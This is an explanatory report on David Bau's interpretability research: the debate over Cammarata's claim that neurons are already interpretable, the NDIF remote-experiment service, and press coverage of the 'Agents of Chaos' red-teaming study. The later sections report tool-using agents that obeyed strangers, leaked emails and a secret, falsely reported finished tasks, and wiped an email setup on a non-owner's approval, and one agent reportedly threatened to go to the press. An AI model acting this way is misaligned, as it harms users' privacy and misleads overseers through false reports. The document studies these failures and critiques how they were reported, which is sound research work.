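Bau asked Mounk whether anyone needs to look deeper than the displayed reasoning, and answered that they do, because models are growing more complex and may compute a good deal that never appears in that reasoning. Google DeepMind's team gives a more cautious answer to a similar question in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its reasoning, and to invent new methods only when those fail.

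In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with an example from Anthropic, whose researchers were studying whether a Claude model could recognise that it was being tested. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations, worked better than more complex methods.

Bau's practice is closer to this approach than his language suggests. The logit lens is a very simple method, and the loan example from the same interview is a narrow question with a practical use. But his goal is different. When Bau calls it an error to accept black boxes, he treats understanding as an obligation for engineers, even before anyone knows how it will be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision* holds that understanding should be justified by its results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, argues that this test is unfair because methods that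 look inside a model take more resources. If researchers compare them only with methods that don't, it argues, the work that continues will be whatever performed better, whether or not it explained anything. That argument would support Bau's position, but he does not make it in either conversation.

The October 2026 dispute is about whether the difficulty was ever as great as researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to a famous neuron in an old image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers have to untangle the network before studying it, which is what sparse autoencoders are for. Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor*,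 he says the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

He reports that ordinary improvements to the old network's design, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 to 100%. He and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had put the interpretable share of GPT-2's neurons at about 1.7%. He thinks many neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one and gained others that grew out of it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

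Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Jacob Hilton said it gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. The digest of the article does not list Bau among those who responded.

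His earlier statements don't settle the question. He told Mounk in June, four months before the essay came out, that in some network designs many individual neurons are meaningful and affect the output. His 2017 work on vision networks had also suggested this. But he also said that most researchers now look for concepts in directions, meaning patterns across many neurons, and he did not say how neatly any given network is organized.

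According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, and Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. Goodfire has since published a second post with more measurements. In one, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but regrets that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' models, whose designs are secret. Bau made the same complaint about secrecy in 2024.

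## How NDIF and the lab's study of AI agents were reported

In May 2024, the month Hutson's feature appeared in Nature, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern $9 million to build NDIF, Bau's attempt to let outside researchers examine the inside of large models. NSF is committing the money in stages, with about $1.6 million at the start and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record. The project runs until April 2028.

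A model can be hard to study even when its weights are public. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte chips used by well-equipped labs can hold. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 had studied models scoring below 40% on a standard multiple-choice exam, where guessing gets about 25%. Much better open-weight models were already available. The team, which includes Bau, thinks the difficulty and cost of running large models may be part of the reason.

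### How an experiment reaches the model and comes back

NDIF keeps one copy of each model running and lets many researchers experiment on it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with a smaller Llama model and the prompt "The truth is the". Using NNsight, the project's software library, a researcher writes a few lines of code that set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

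Before running those lines, NNsight records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations with links to the model's own calculations. Links called getters take numbers out of the model, and links called setters put numbers back in. The links must not form a loop. An experiment can read layer 10 and use the result to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

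The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF's server, which passes it to the machines that hold the model. A very large model is split across several machines, each of which receives the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters. Together they run the prompt, carry out the researcher's operations between the model's steps, and collect the results. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving. The researcher's changes apply only to that run, so the model is unaltered for the next user.

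NDIF keeps models loaded, so researchers skip the loading time, which grows almost in proportion to a model's size. Sending an experiment over the network adds some time, but in the team's tests NDIF was faster than a machine allocated to the researcher for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

By April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* offered a free access key to the service, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama 3.1 405B among the available models. People who don't write code can run experiments in a web browser. The software works anywhere, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded computers are for researchers and educational users with an American affiliation or collaborator. Research done with the service includes studies of how models represent concepts across languages, according to *NDIF*, a conference abstract from Northeastern.

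### Announcements and echoes

Most public accounts of NDIF come from the institutions behind it. NSF, Northeastern and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which supplies the computers, each announced the award. All three quote NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, as saying that researchers "will be able peer inside" the black box, with the same missing "to". NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* also reuses Bau's statement from the NSF release. Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Taps Northeastern University to Study Impact of Generative AI Use* is a short item based on the same announcement.

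Independent reporting on NDIF is hard to find. None of the three institutions quoted anyone without a stake in the project, so readers got no independent view of its importance. Official news has also been out of date. In 2026, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, an update on a national programme of AI resources, still described what NDIF "will provide", although the service was already running.

The fullest announcement of NDIF is Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence*. It gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of black boxes. Much further down, it says that researchers will use models from companies such as Meta and Mistral, because OpenAI and Google have not given outside researchers direct access to theirs. The article is accurate as a whole, but someone who stopped halfway could think that NDIF was about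 to give researchers access to ChatGPT. Bau is clearer in the NSF release, where he promises access to "the largest open AI models".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of access to closed models a key limitation. They argue that companies could adopt the same system because users send experiments to a model and can probe it "without taking custody of the weights", in the words of *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, another paper from the lab. But Fiotto-Kaufman's team warn that transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses, so a company would still have to decide which experiments to allow.

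Northeastern also claimed that no infrastructure with NDIF's capability existed, which was too broad. Anthropic already had Garçon, an internal system that lets its researchers inspect and alter large models on remote machines, though each user needs a separate copy of the model. The open-source project Petals spreads a model across many users' computers. Researchers can alter activations in Petals, but they must download them, change them locally and send them back. In the NDIF team's tests, NDIF was much faster than Petals at this kind of experiment.

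NSF made the narrower claim that the capability was "currently unavailable in academia". Garçon doesn't contradict that claim, but Petals did offer academics part of what NDIF promised. NDIF's advance was to let many people run detailed experiments on one shared copy of a model without interfering with each other or moving large amounts of data.

In the Northeastern article, Bau compared using NDIF to putting an AI's head in an MRI machine that can read every neuron at every moment. If anything, the comparison understates what NDIF can do, because NDIF also lets researchers change activations, while a scanner only observes.

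The university's news site covered the subject again in 2025 in a story about an open project to study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. NDIF hosts versions of one such model, DeepSeek-R1.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Journalists took far more interest in the lab's study of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can send emails or run programs as well as write text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty researchers spent two weeks working with six agents and trying to make them fail. Natalie Shapira, a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern, is the first of the paper's 38 authors, and Bau is the last.

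The team built the agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, email and long-term memory and lets it control a computer. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which kept it away from anyone's personal files. The agents could rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could talk to it.

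The agents were only partly autonomous. People started most of their actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through the study.

The paper contains eleven case studies of what went wrong or could have. Agents followed instructions from strangers, accepted a false identity and started processes with no end point. One gave a list of 124 emails to someone who was not its owner. Another refused to disclose a made-up Social Security number but later did. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which is particularly dangerous with agents because people and other programs may act on the false report.

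In five other cases, the attempts mostly failed. For example, agents refused to forge an email or tamper with data, and one agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests.

All four press accounts discussed here retell an incident with an agent called Ash, which belonged to Chris Wendler, another postdoctoral researcher. Shapira asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine, lost access to its mail and claimed that the secret was gone. Wendler could still see the email on the provider's website.

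None of the four accounts mentions that Shapira approved the reset twice. In Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage*, Will Knight wrote that she urged the agent, Ash, to find another solution and that, "to her amazement", it disabled the email application. Readers would assume that Ash did this without asking, when in fact it asked a stranger instead of its owner. That points to a different fault and probably a different remedy.

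### What two weeks of testing can establish

Shapira and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. They wanted to show that serious failures can happen under realistic conditions, which takes only one example, whether the breach came on the third attempt or the three-hundredth. The researchers improvised their tests and chose which cases to write up, so readers cannot calculate from the paper how often an agent would leak an email.

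The study also can't rank the two models, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and used different chat servers, either of which could explain a difference in behaviour.

OpenClaw's developers intend each agent to serve one trusted person, and they warn in their security guidance against letting several people talk to it. In a later web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow this guidance and call the result a "homebrewed" system. They also note that the agents' unrestricted access to their machines departed from OpenClaw's default settings. Neither admission appears in the February paper's description of the setup. The failures are still relevant to anyone who runs agents this way, but they are weaker evidence about how OpenClaw behaves when used as its developers recommend.

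### How the press told the story

Knight reported OpenClaw's warning about multiple users, as did Tangermann in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, a Futurism article that draws partly on Wired. Of the four, only Tangermann mentioned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* called the study exploratory and described several failed attacks. None of the four mentioned that the researchers had not tried to measure how often agents fail.

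Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* overstated the study's findings the most. It says the agents "routinely" offered private information without direct prompting, a frequency the study cannot support. The article's evidence is one conversation in which an agent refused to arrange a meeting but volunteered a researcher's email address.

The university did report the agents' better behaviour, including their rejection of people who impersonated their owners. But unlike The Decoder, it left out the paper's reservation about one such success. Two agents had correctly identified a message as fraudulent, but they checked it through the same account that the sender claimed to have taken over.

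The Decoder's account is the most detailed and, on the whole, the most reliable. It explained that Ash had reset only its local email program and that the message survived. Northeastern's article reported that Ash reset "the entire email server", an error that is partly understandable because Shapira and colleagues also use the word "server" in places. The Decoder was less careful when it blamed OpenClaw's default setup for having too few guardrails, because the researchers had loosened some of the defaults.

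The plainest mistake was in Futurism, where Tangermann called Bau a "PhD student" in a sentence about an agent discovering that Bau was in charge of the lab. A copy of the article from 29 March 2026 still contains the error and has no correction note.

The story in the same passage grew when it was retold. Bau told Knight that agents had sent him urgent-sounding emails with complaints such as "Nobody is paying attention to me". Knight added that one agent had talked about taking its concerns to the press. Tangermann wrote that agents were "alarmed" to find themselves in a test, and that one threatened Bau with going to the press. Wired did not report any alarm about being tested or any threat.

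Bau spoke to Wired about the speed of change and who is responsible for what agents do. He said he is used to explaining to other people how quickly AI is improving, but this year "I've found myself on the other side of the wall".

### Guilt without a look inside

The word "guilt" stands out in the coverage. Knight put it in quotation marks in his text, but Wired's headline described agents as "guilt-tripped" without quotation marks. Northeastern called the agents "easily guilt tripped", The Decoder used "emotional blackmail" in a heading, and Tangermann wrote that agents "gaslight" people by falsely reporting success.

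Ash behaved in a way that an observer would call guilt in a person. It had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them complained. Each time the researcher rejected a remedy, Ash offered a larger one, until it had agreed to delete parts of its memory and leave the chat server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying.

Shapira and colleagues also put "guilt" in quotation marks and state that they make no claims about the agents' inner experience or internal representations. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they refer to Ash's "virtuous self-perception" and describe the agent as convinced that its actions were morally justified. The press exaggerated emotional language that was already in the paper.

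The researchers hypothesize that Ash gave way because its training rewarded helpfulness and responsiveness to distress. The Decoder reported this as a finding. The team could not test the hypothesis because they observed only what the agents wrote and did. Although they worked in an interpretability lab, they did not use probes or causal tracing, or change any activations. Four of the six agents, including Ash, ran on a model with public weights, so researchers with enough computing power could look for the parts of the model that respond to a complaint and check whether changing them alters what the agent concedes.
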